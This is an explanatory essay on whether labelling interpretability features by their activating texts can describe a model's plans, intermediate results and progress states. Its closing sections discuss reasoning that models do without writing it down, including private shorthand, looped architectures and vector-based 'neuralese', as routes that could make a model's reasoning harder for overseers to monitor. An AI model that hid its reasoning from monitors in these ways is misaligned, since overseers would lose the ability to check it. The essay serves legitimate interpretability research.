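# Can interpretability that labels internal states by matching text work on models that compute mostly about their own reasoning?

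## What the question assumes about features, layers and chains of thought

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained AI model computes between its input and its output. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a large language model, but nobody records what the intermediate results stand for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. To do this at scale, they often collect the passages of text in which an internal state is most active and describe what those passages have in common. A state that is most active in passages about Texas gets the label "Texas".

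Labeling internal states by matching text works well for states that represent something in the text. But a model may also compute things that are not in the text, such as a word it will produce several tokens later, a partial result, or how much of a task remains. People disagree about whether labels drawn from matching text can describe these states, and following the disagreement requires some vocabulary.

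### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and produces one new token at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer depends on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

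At every token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another study of Anthropic's models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention moves information between token positions, for instance from "Dallas" to "is". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes information within a single position. The layers form a stack, and a layer's depth is its position in that stack as a percentage, so the twentieth layer of forty is at 50%.

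At the first layer, the vector at the word "is" holds little more than the identity of that word. At the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score. If the model reaches the answer by way of Texas, the vectors at the layers in between must contain something that represents Texas.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

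Looking for a feature in a single neuron, one of the units inside an MLP, usually fails because a neuron often responds to a mixture of apparently unrelated inputs, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of labelling methods. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons.

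Researchers look for features, which are directions or units in the model's internal activity that they treat as representing one thing. The definition is loose, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on a model's vectors while leaving the model itself alone. It first encodes a vector $h$ as a list of coefficients $z$, one for each feature in a large dictionary. It keeps only a few of these coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Then it decodes: it multiplies each remaining coefficient by the direction of its feature and adds up the results, to get an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original vector. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies,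 write this as

$$z = f_\theta(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a constant offset. A common training objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right].$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the SAE for using too many features or using them too strongly. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some designs drop the second term and keep a fixed number of coefficients for each input.

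Neither term involves meaning. An SAE produces numbered directions, which a person or another model must then name, usually by studying the texts that activate each one most. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call this step "sometimes-difficult" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The directions also may not match concepts exactly. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how one concept can split across several features, and how a specialised feature can absorb part of a broader one, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is missing.

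For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. An SAE learns to reproduce a vector, while a transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP does to a vector, which makes it easier to follow how one feature influences the next. Their transcoder had 30 million features across all the model's layers. The features active on the prompt included some for Dallas, Texas and capitals, and others that the team labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas features helped activate the Texas features, which combined with the capital features to promote "Austin", and a more direct path to the answer operated in parallel.

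### Editing internal states and reading them

A map of this kind is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the model's features. Steering adds or strengthens a feature, and ablation removes it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. In another experiment, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the "Texas" state is a step on the way to the answer and not just a by-product of reading about Dallas.

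Edits can still give misleading results. An SAE never reproduces a vector exactly, so replacing the original vector with an edited reconstruction changes both the feature and whatever the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes to the original vector, $h' = h + D(z' - z)$, where $z'$ is the edited list of coefficients. Even then, the edit can change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Conversely, removing a feature that the model does use may have no effect if a second pathway produces the same result.

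A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a model's internal activity, without interfering with the model. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses probes to estimate how important each step of a model's written reasoning is, and checks whether surface cues, such as the step's position and length, predict importance equally well. Unlike an SAE, a probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. It can also find information that the model never uses. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens from its internal activity, even though the task requires no planning.

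### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For the Dallas prompt, it might be "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", and anyone could read the middle step. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead computed "Texas" as an intermediate state, which is something a model works out on the way to its answer without writing it down.

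Reasoning models are models that developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *open weight training practices and implications for cot* reviews models whose weights anyone can download and finds that developers start training nearly all of them in much the same way, by fine-tuning on curated examples of written reasoning. In the recipe it describes, developers then apply reinforcement learning on standard reasoning problems, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

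A model that writes out its reasoning still computes internally. Each token of a chain of thought takes a full pass through the layers, and any pass may involve intermediate states of its own. Most current methods for tracing this computation explain the choice of one specific token, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, while complex behaviour unfolds over long stretches of output. The unwritten part of the reasoning is not shrinking. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that models reason better without a written chain as their underlying ability to predict text improves.

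### The argument that text-matching labels fail

The case against the labels has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The method names an internal state by what its activating texts share.
2. In capable models, a large share of the computation concerns the model's own plans, intermediate results and progress.
3. The texts on which such states occur share nothing that reveals them.
4. So the method mislabels or misses a large share of the computation.

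Premise 1 describes standard practice. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to run a large collection of text through the model, take the examples that most activate a feature, and have a second language model describe them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes what causes a component to activate from what that activation does, and favors descriptions that cover both. The usual procedure provides evidence only about the cause, and that evidence is correlational.

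Premise 2 is that models compute plans, partial results and progress, and that these make up a large share of their computation. Hanna and Ameisen give a small, clear example of planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. In Qwen-3 models, features for "accountant" were already active at that point, and ablating such features made "an" less likely on prompts where it was the right answer. Progress can leave a trace too. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a test in which a Claude model was asked to count to five and introspect. The paper's method for listing the words that a state disposes the model to say turned up "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. It is harder to establish how much of a model's computation is of this kind. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning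 increases with model size, but that even the large models they tested seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *Verbalizable Representations* describes the states that a model can put into words as a small set amid a much larger volume of automatic processing, though Premise 2 also counts plans, partial results and progress that the model can't put into words.

The question depends mostly on premise 3. Text about plans is different from a plan that the model has formed. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, a feature from the middle layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has the automatic label "references to plans and strategies". A passage about a company's five-year strategy fits that label, but the sentence about financial records doesn't, even though a model that completes it with "an accountant" may well have a plan. If a feature did mark the model's own plans, it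 might be active in recipes, proofs and love letters, and a reader who compared those passages would find nothing in common or settle on an accidental similarity. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) includes a scoring guide that allows for something similar. The guide has a category for features that promote words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and it treats the surrounding text as secondary for these features. Its example is a feature that is active at various points of transition.

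The conclusion also requires premise 3 to be true of many of the states in premise 2. If it is true of only a few, the method makes some mistakes but does not miss a large share of the states. The argument also assumes that the features are real. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises a more radical objection, that methods such as SAEs may find patterns in a model's activity that the model's own computation does not use. In that case, better labels would not help.

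### What would count as the method surviving

There are three possible outcomes for any feature, and they depend on the difference between its content (what it stands for) and its role (how the model is using it at that moment).

The label may be right. "Say a capital", from the Dallas prompt, describes both what the feature concerns and what it does. Experiments support this label, because when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that group of features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. If most features for plans, partial results and progress have labels this good, premise 3 is false and the method still works.

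The label may be wrong. Suppose a feature tracks how much of a task is left, but the text that activates it most strongly happens to be numbered lists. An automatic labeller could easily call it "numbered lists". Anyone who relied on that label would expect steering to produce more lists and wouldn't know that the feature tracks progress. A vague label such as "various technical text" also fails, because a reader can't use it to predict anything. If labels for the states in premise 2 usually fail in these ways, the argument succeeds.

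A label may instead describe the content correctly but leave out its role. The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found appear simply to represent the planned word wherever it turns up, rather than being specific to planning. "Accountant" is then a correct label, but a reader cannot learn from it that the model is using the word as a plan and that the plan is affecting the choice of "an". The method can still list what the model is representing, but finding the role requires something else, such as an ablation or a map of which features influenced which. The omission matters to someone checking a model for plans that it has not written down, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the model represents Texas at all.

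## How internal states are labelled by matching text

The standard way to label features began as a way to label neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and then to score the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the procedure to SAE features, added scoring methods that need less compute and released the code.

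### From a text collection to a label

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through the model in chunks of 256 tokens. At each token they recorded the activation of every feature, which is the feature's coefficient in the SAE's list $z$. For each feature they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active somewhere. They marked the active tokens, listed their activations after each passage, and asked a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for a short description of the pattern, which became the feature's label. One feature was active on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

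The label depends heavily on which passages the second model sees. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the highest activations, they got concise labels that fitted those passages but missed much of the other text that activated the feature. Passages drawn evenly from every tenth of the activation range sometimes produced labels too broad to mean anything. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, had found that labels for GPT-2 features scored better when written from passages across the whole range than from the top passages alone.

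Paulo and colleagues expected 32-token passages to be enough for most features, but not for features that depend on longer stretches of text, which they left for future work. A feature that tracked progress through a long proof could easily be one of these, because a 32-token passage may not show how far along the proof is.

The procedure has changed little since. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a 2026 forum post, lists four labelling methods in use on Neuronpedia, all of which have a language model look for what a feature's top passages have in common. The explaining models are newer, and some researchers now have the labelling done by an agent, a language model that can run its own tests and revise the label. EleutherAI's library, now called Delphi, remains a common baseline.

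### Scoring the label

Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. A language model reads the label and a passage, without seeing the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

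A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation. OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title, reports that just over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. This is partly because neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

Simulation also has its own problems. The test set usually mixes random passages with those that activate the neuron most, so it includes few near misses. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marked every "stop" would still get a high correlation. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns. Their survey nevertheless lists eleven studies that used simulation.

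Paulo and colleagues preferred to treat a label as a classifier that should separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. In a test called detection, a language model reads the label and several passages and picks the ones that should activate the feature. EleutherAI's version uses 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages that don't activate the feature. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two groups, so a language model that marked every passage as active would score 0.5.

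Fuzzing tests a label at the level of tokens. Every passage activates the feature, but some have the wrong tokens marked, and the judge has to decide which passages are marked correctly. For each feature, EleutherAI marked 50 passages correctly and 20 incorrectly. A label that names the right word but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to run both. The judge was bad at recognizing the incorrect marks, even though EleutherAI had placed them at random.

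Two other scores use the same division into activating and silent passages. Surprisal scoring measures how much a label $z$ helps a language model predict a passage $x$, compared with a fixed dummy label $\tilde{z}$:

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

Embedding scoring converts the label and the passages into vectors and measures how close each passage is to the label. The final score is the probability that a randomly chosen passage that activates the internal state ranks above a randomly chosen one that doesn't.

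All of these tests use passages from an existing collection. A stricter test is to have a language model write new sentences from the label and check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this with about 300 labels of GPT-2 features, and for a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences did not activate the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) set a similarly strict standard, under which a neuron should be active on all text that refers to the concept in its label and on no other text. Even the labels that Bills and colleagues were most confident in had high error rates by this standard.

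Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a more lenient test based on new sentences. A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. The researchers run all ten through the model being studied and take the feature's highest activation in each sentence. They count the label as faithful if the average for the first group is higher:

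$$\bar{m}_{\text{activating}} > \bar{m}_{\text{neutral}}$$

### A label that passes and is still wrong

Suppose that a feature has the label "deadlines" and that the ten sentences give these activations. All the numbers are invented.

| Sentence that should activate the feature | Highest activation | Neutral sentence | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline for applications is Friday. | 9 | The cat slept on the sofa. | 0 |
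| She missed the deadline by an hour. | 7 | Copper conducts electricity well. | 0 |
| The editor moved the deadline to May. | 5 | He painted the fence green. | 1 |
| The rent is due on Monday. | 0 | The soup needs more salt. | 0 |
| Hand in your essay before midnight. | 0 | Two rivers meet near the town. | 0 |

The averages are 4.2 and 0.2, so the label passes easily. But the feature doesn't activate on two of the five sentences about deadlines, which suggests that it responds to the word "deadline" rather than the idea. The label would pass even if the feature activated on only the first of the five, because the average would still be 1.8.

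Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a score that catches this. They measure coverage, the share of matching sentences on which the feature is active above a threshold, and boundary rejection, the share of near-miss sentences on which it is not. A near miss for "deadlines" might be "The meeting starts at noon". They combine the two shares with a harmonic mean:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Act} \cdot \text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}$$

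In the invented example, coverage is 0.6. If the feature did not activate on any near miss, boundary rejection would be 1 and the combined score 0.75. The label would still fail, because Liu and colleagues require at least 0.8 on both coverage and boundary rejection.

### Labels that depend on the text collection

Some labelling errors are unrelated to plans or reasoning. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a different text collection can produce a different label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, reports that a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could appear to represent one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible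 English sentences. They found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, so labelling directions instead of single neurons does not automatically solve the problem.

The choice of collection also determines which features get a label at all. In one SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never activated on their 10 million tokens, but only 1% never activated on text closer to the SAE's training data. A sample of ordinary web text may likewise rarely trigger states that arise mainly while a model is solving a problem.

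### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Leo Gao noticed while working on the original OpenAI project that its labels tended to be too broad. More recent labels have the same fault. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a feature of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that was labelled "English negative contractions using n't". The feature responded to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't".

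Labels drawn from a handful of top passages can be too narrow. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* labelled 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using the five passages that most activated each one, then tested the labels on the passages ranked sixth to fifteenth. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. One label was about Redbubble, a site that sells printed goods. The feature's top three passages mentioned Redbubble, but the seventh was a note about a software bug fix and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

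Five passages are very few, and the author accepts that the test was badly designed. But the Redbubble feature's passages may also have no common theme for any label to capture. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a LessWrong post from a research programme's autumn 2025 cohort, report that top passages often look clean, while the weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier.

### Features that miss matching text

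When a feature doesn't activate on a sentence that fits its label, the problem may be the label or the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated the feature by testing it without its label. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples. To measure this, they showed a language model 15 activating passages, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature.

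Most features did well. Of 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of labels, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 had 0.2 or lower. The failures do not seem to be due to poorly generated texts. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, looked at 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

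Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The drop may be partly due to concepts splitting across features.

Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare in their sample and features that stopped activating when they cut the passages to about ten tokens on either side. This left 2,061 of 10,000 features. They point out that the filter favors simple features that do not depend on long contexts. The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence about features for plans or progress, which may well need the context that the filter removed.

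### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels by hand. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared Delphi's label for each with one written by a person. Nineteen labels failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activated the feature, although the feature was better explained by its effect on the model's output.
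- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for what the pair summarized in 14 as temporal information in formal event announcements.
- Two were factually wrong. One of them described "short substrings" when the feature responded to tokens ending in "u".

The audit is small, covers a single layer, and applies a demanding standard, since a label could fail just for being hard to read. Without the three unclear labels, the failure rate is 32%. The post also overstates the evidence on sensitivity by saying Tian and colleagues found that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The seven output features are still the most important result for premise 3, the claim that the activating texts share nothing that reveals the state. They make up 14% of the sample and come from a small model that was not solving hard problems.

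The usual scores did not reveal the problem with these features. One feature predicted that the next word would relate to applications. The human label that described this scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. Across 27 features, labels by human experts averaged 58% and Delphi's averaged 85%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human labels were more accurate but harder for the judge to apply, because they included qualifications and edge cases. For one feature, the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Some of the human labels may have been worse, but detection only tests whether a label identifies the passages that activate a feature, not whether it correctly describes what the feature does after it activates.

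Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give another reason to distrust high scores. They trained three versions of SAEs in which some parts were random. In the first, the feature directions were fixed at random values. In the second, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. In the third, the part that determines when each feature activates was fixed at random values. Labels for the features of these SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones. A good score therefore shows that a label fits the text on which a feature is active, but not that the model itself uses the feature.

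### What better sampling and testing can repair

Defenders of the method reply that most of these faults come from taking shortcuts. A labeller shown only the passages that activate a state most strongly will write labels that are too narrow, and a test without near misses won't catch labels that are too broad, but both problems have known remedies.

OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on the neuron's responses to them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose negative examples similar to the activating sentences, which exposes overly broad labels that random negatives would miss. They also improved the labels by revising them repeatedly and using a structured format that could describe several distinct patterns.

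Agents automate this cycle of guessing and testing. The SAGE agent that corrected the "n't" label starts with four candidate labels, writes text to test each one, and then accepts, rejects or refines it according to the activations. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 for both. Their main test measures whether new text written from the label activates the feature. SAGE did better in all twelve combinations of model and layer, averaging 0.59 against 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method, but text written from many of its labels still doesn't reliably activate the feature. The gap was smaller for predicting activations in existing text, where SAGE averaged 0.71 against 0.64.

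Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test each candidate label on twelve sentences that should activate the feature and twelve matched controls. One original label described knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, and the revised labels identified the informal French it had missed. A revised label won for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels. These totals are less persuasive than the individual corrections, because the agent could make up to four revisions, and if four revised labels and the original were all equally good, a revised label would still win 80% of the time.

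Liu and colleagues report the highest scores. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, their agent's labels scored 91.4% on the combined measure of coverage and boundary rejection, against 78.3% for SAGE. The agent probably has an advantage because it revises its labels in response to this same measure, but the measure is demanding. An average above 90% means that, for most of these features, a careful labeller can describe what text activates them and where the boundary lies.

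The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built did not repeat this success. It averaged 81.6% over three standard scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi, although it fixed some labels that Delphi had got wrong. It could steer the model to see how a feature affected the output, but it seldom did so because the results did not raise its score. In one run it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain two percentage points. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling a million features would cost at least $390,000. At that price, it makes sense to use agents for the few features that matter to an investigation rather than for a whole dictionary.

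The remedies work well for the faults they target. Near misses and repeated tests can show that a feature responds to "can't" and not to "don't", and a wider sample can correct a label based on five odd passages. These improve the description of what activates a feature, but that description may reveal little about what the feature does. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter or counting sentences. The label "periods" would be accurate in both cases and would pass every test of matching text.

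EleutherAI found a harder case in a small model that classified biographies. One feature was active on various function words and punctuation marks, and the labelling model found no interesting pattern in the words before them. It labelled the feature correctly only when it was also given the words the feature promoted, including "she", "her" and "herself". EleutherAI concluded that features for intermediate computation are "incompatible with methods that directly explain features from properties of the input". Testing a correct label for this feature by detection would require the judge to predict, from the preceding text alone, whether the model was about to favor a gendered pronoun.

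## What it means for a computation to be about the model's own reasoning

A computation can be about the model's own reasoning in several ways. An internal state may hold something that the model has worked out but not yet written, as EleutherAI's pronoun feature did. It may respond to reasoning that the model has already written, such as "so x must be even". Or it may track how the reasoning is going, for example that the last step is probably wrong, that the task is half finished, or that the model is about to go back and try something else. Text-matching labels work much better for some of these cases than for others.

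### Reasoning that the model has already written

Within a single pass through a standard model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A layer can use what earlier layers computed, at the current token or at previous ones, but a result that first appears at layer 40 cannot get back to layer 2. The model can get around this by writing the intermediate result as text, which becomes input for the next step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this chain of thought to the working people jot down for a hard maths problem.

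Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24 + 9, and it writes "17 × 24 is 408". On the next pass, "408" enters the first layer just as it would if the user had typed it. States that respond to "408", to a stated assumption, or to "let me check that" therefore have activating examples. A researcher can collect these from the model's own chains of thought and label the states in the usual way.

So the method can in principle handle a state that responds to written reasoning, if the collection of texts includes chains of thought and the passages are long enough to show what the state depends on.

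Labelling internal states by matching text also requires that someone can read the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, whether a person can follow the chain of thought, from coverage, whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. If a model reasoned in a private shorthand, its features would still have activating examples, but a labeller might not be able to tell what those examples had in common.

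### Results and plans that are not on the page

Now suppose the model answers "417" straight away. If it multiplied first, some internal state held 408. What trace did that state leave in the text?

In one sense there is a complete trace. The model's weights are fixed, so the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is a function of the tokens up to that point:

$$h_t^{\ell} = F_\ell(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

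The same text always produces the same state, apart from tiny numerical differences. The passages that activate a feature therefore always have something in common, even if it is only that the model computes the same result from them. So Premise 3, the claim that the activating texts share nothing that reveals the state, must be about what a labeller can recognise, not about what information the texts contain.

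The 408 example shows how a labeller might fail. A feature for the unwritten product could be active on "17 × 24", "12 × 34" and "8 × 51", which have no number in common. A labeller that goes by the wording would call the feature "multiplication problems", which is much too broad. It would have to do the multiplication to see that each product is 408. Current language models can do this easily, so a better labeller fixes the problem here. Labelling is harder when the labeller doesn't know which calculation to try, as with the pronoun feature, or when the calculation is long.

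The label could also come out right more easily, because the model may use the same feature for a number it has computed and a number it has read. The feature for 408 would then also be active on invoices that contain the number and on phone numbers from San Jose, where 408 is an area code. A label based on those passages would be "the number 408", which would also be correct for the multiplication. The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found seem to work this way. Where models reuse features like this, labels based on ordinary text can be good even for states that such text rarely triggers.

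Plans can also leave a trace later in the text, when the model carries them out. But the standard procedure runs the model on text that people wrote. When a model reads a human poem in which one line ends with "night", its internal activity may already favor "light" as the next rhyme. If the poet chose "bright", the labeller sees the wrong word. If the model had written the poem, "light" would probably be there. This is a reason to collect activating examples from the model's own output, and to show the labeller the text after the active token as well as the text before it. These changes won't help with a plan that the model drops, or with a number like 408 that it uses but never writes.

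### States that track the reasoning itself

Words like "doubt" and "noticing" come from human psychology, but here they can have modest, testable meanings that don't require the model to experience anything. A doubt state is one that becomes more active as the model's current answer becomes more likely to be wrong, and that affects what the model does next, for example by making it check the answer. A progress state is one that varies with how much of the task is left.

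These states usually appear in the text as a relation between two parts of it. For example, a model that has written "1, 2, 3, 4," is nearly done if it was asked to count to five, but not yet halfway if it was asked to count to ten. A labeller can see the difference only if the passage includes the request. Similarly, if the correct total is 417, a feature that is active on "So the total is 427" but not on "So the total is 417" could be tracking the mistake. A labeller that didn't check the addition might conclude that the feature represents 427.

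It is also unclear whether models represent their own reasoning differently from other people's. Models learn from a lot of text in which people hesitate, correct themselves and leave lists unfinished, so one feature might represent uncertainty about a calculation regardless of who is doing it. In that case, ordinary text would contain plenty of examples that activate the feature, and "uncertainty about a calculation" would be an accurate label. But if the model has a separate feature for the reliability of its own answers, a collection of web text may contain no clear examples. Researchers could test this by presenting the same chain of thought twice, once as the model's own work and once as a quotation from a user, and comparing the activations.

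### Content and role in three hard cases

A feature's content, what it stands for, should be much the same wherever the feature is active. Its role is specific to an occasion: what produced the activation there, and what the activation changed. Ablation measures part of the role. For a prompt $x$ and a possible next token $y$, a researcher can compare the model's prediction with and without the feature:

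$$\Delta(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, a \leftarrow 0)$$

Here $a \leftarrow 0$ means setting the feature's activation to zero. If $\Delta(y)$ is positive, the feature made $y$ more likely on that prompt. Activating examples show how $a$ varies from text to text but don't measure $\Delta$, so a labeller who infers the feature's role from them is guessing.

The content and role of a feature such as "say a capital" are hard to separate, but in other cases a label can get one right and the other wrong.

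**A feature active on the word "Wait".** Its content could be the word itself, the fact that the writer is taking something back, or the fact that the previous step is likely to be wrong. In the chains of thought of reasoning models these often occur together, so the top passages may fit all three descriptions. Invented sentences can separate them:

| Text | If it represents the word | If it represents a retraction | If it represents a likely error |
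|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for me at the station. | Active | Silent | Silent |
| 408 + 9 is 417. Wait, that can't be right. | Active | Active | Silent |
| 408 + 9 is 417. Hold on, that can't be right. | Silent | Active | Silent |
| 408 + 9 is 427. | Silent | Silent | Active |

Matching text can therefore determine the feature's content in this case, but not its role, and only if someone thinks of the last sentence. A feature that represents retractions might make the model redo the sum, or it might only affect the style of the next few words before the model repeats the same answer. Telling these apart requires steering or ablation, and checking the reasoning that follows, not just the next word.

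Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active before the model began the line. Suppose the planned word is "light" and the model uses the same feature for "light" everywhere. Most of the feature's activating examples will be about lamps and windows, so the label "light" will describe its content correctly but miss its role as a planned rhyme. One of the weaker examples might be a line break in a poem, before the word has appeared. That passage is the best clue to the role, but a labeller shown only the top passages would miss it, and one shown that passage too would probably treat it as noise.

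A feature might represent that the model is nearly done with a task. On web text, the end of a task usually coincides with a conventional ending, such as "Yours sincerely" or the last line of a recipe, so the label "closing phrases" would fit nearly all of the top passages and get a good detection score. But the label would be wrong if the feature were also active in the middle of a paragraph, just after the step that completed a proof. To catch this, a labeller would need examples of finished work with no formal ending, and of unfinished work with one. These examples still wouldn't show what the feature does. It might make the model stop or begin a summary, or it might have no effect.

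The rhyme label is incomplete, but a reader who searched for the features active at the line break would still find "light" among them. The label "closing phrases" is a more serious problem because a search for progress features would miss that feature entirely. Premise 3 is therefore most likely to be true of states that track the reasoning, because no word in the text corresponds to them and they tend to occur alongside things that do have a corresponding word.

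### Models that reason in vectors

The unwritten states described so far all occur between one written token and the next. Some models can reason for many steps without writing anything, and they are the hardest case for labels made by matching text.

In a looped model, the vector goes through the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. If $B$ is the block and $T$ is the number of loops, then

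$$h^{(k+1)} = B\big(h^{(k)}\big), \qquad k = 0, \ldots, T-1.$$

A block of 20 layers that runs four times gives each token 80 layers of processing. A result from the end of the block can return to its beginning without the model outputting it as text.

An ordinary model ends each pass by choosing a token, and the next pass starts from the vector that stands for that token. Another design skips the choice and starts the next pass from the final vector itself. It may do this for many steps before it returns to text. This can carry much more information between passes, because a choice among 131,072 tokens carries at most 17 bits, while a vector in a large model contains thousands of numbers. Commentators often call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

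These designs may already be in use in leading models. Hashim wrote after *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover says Astra is reportedly a looped model.

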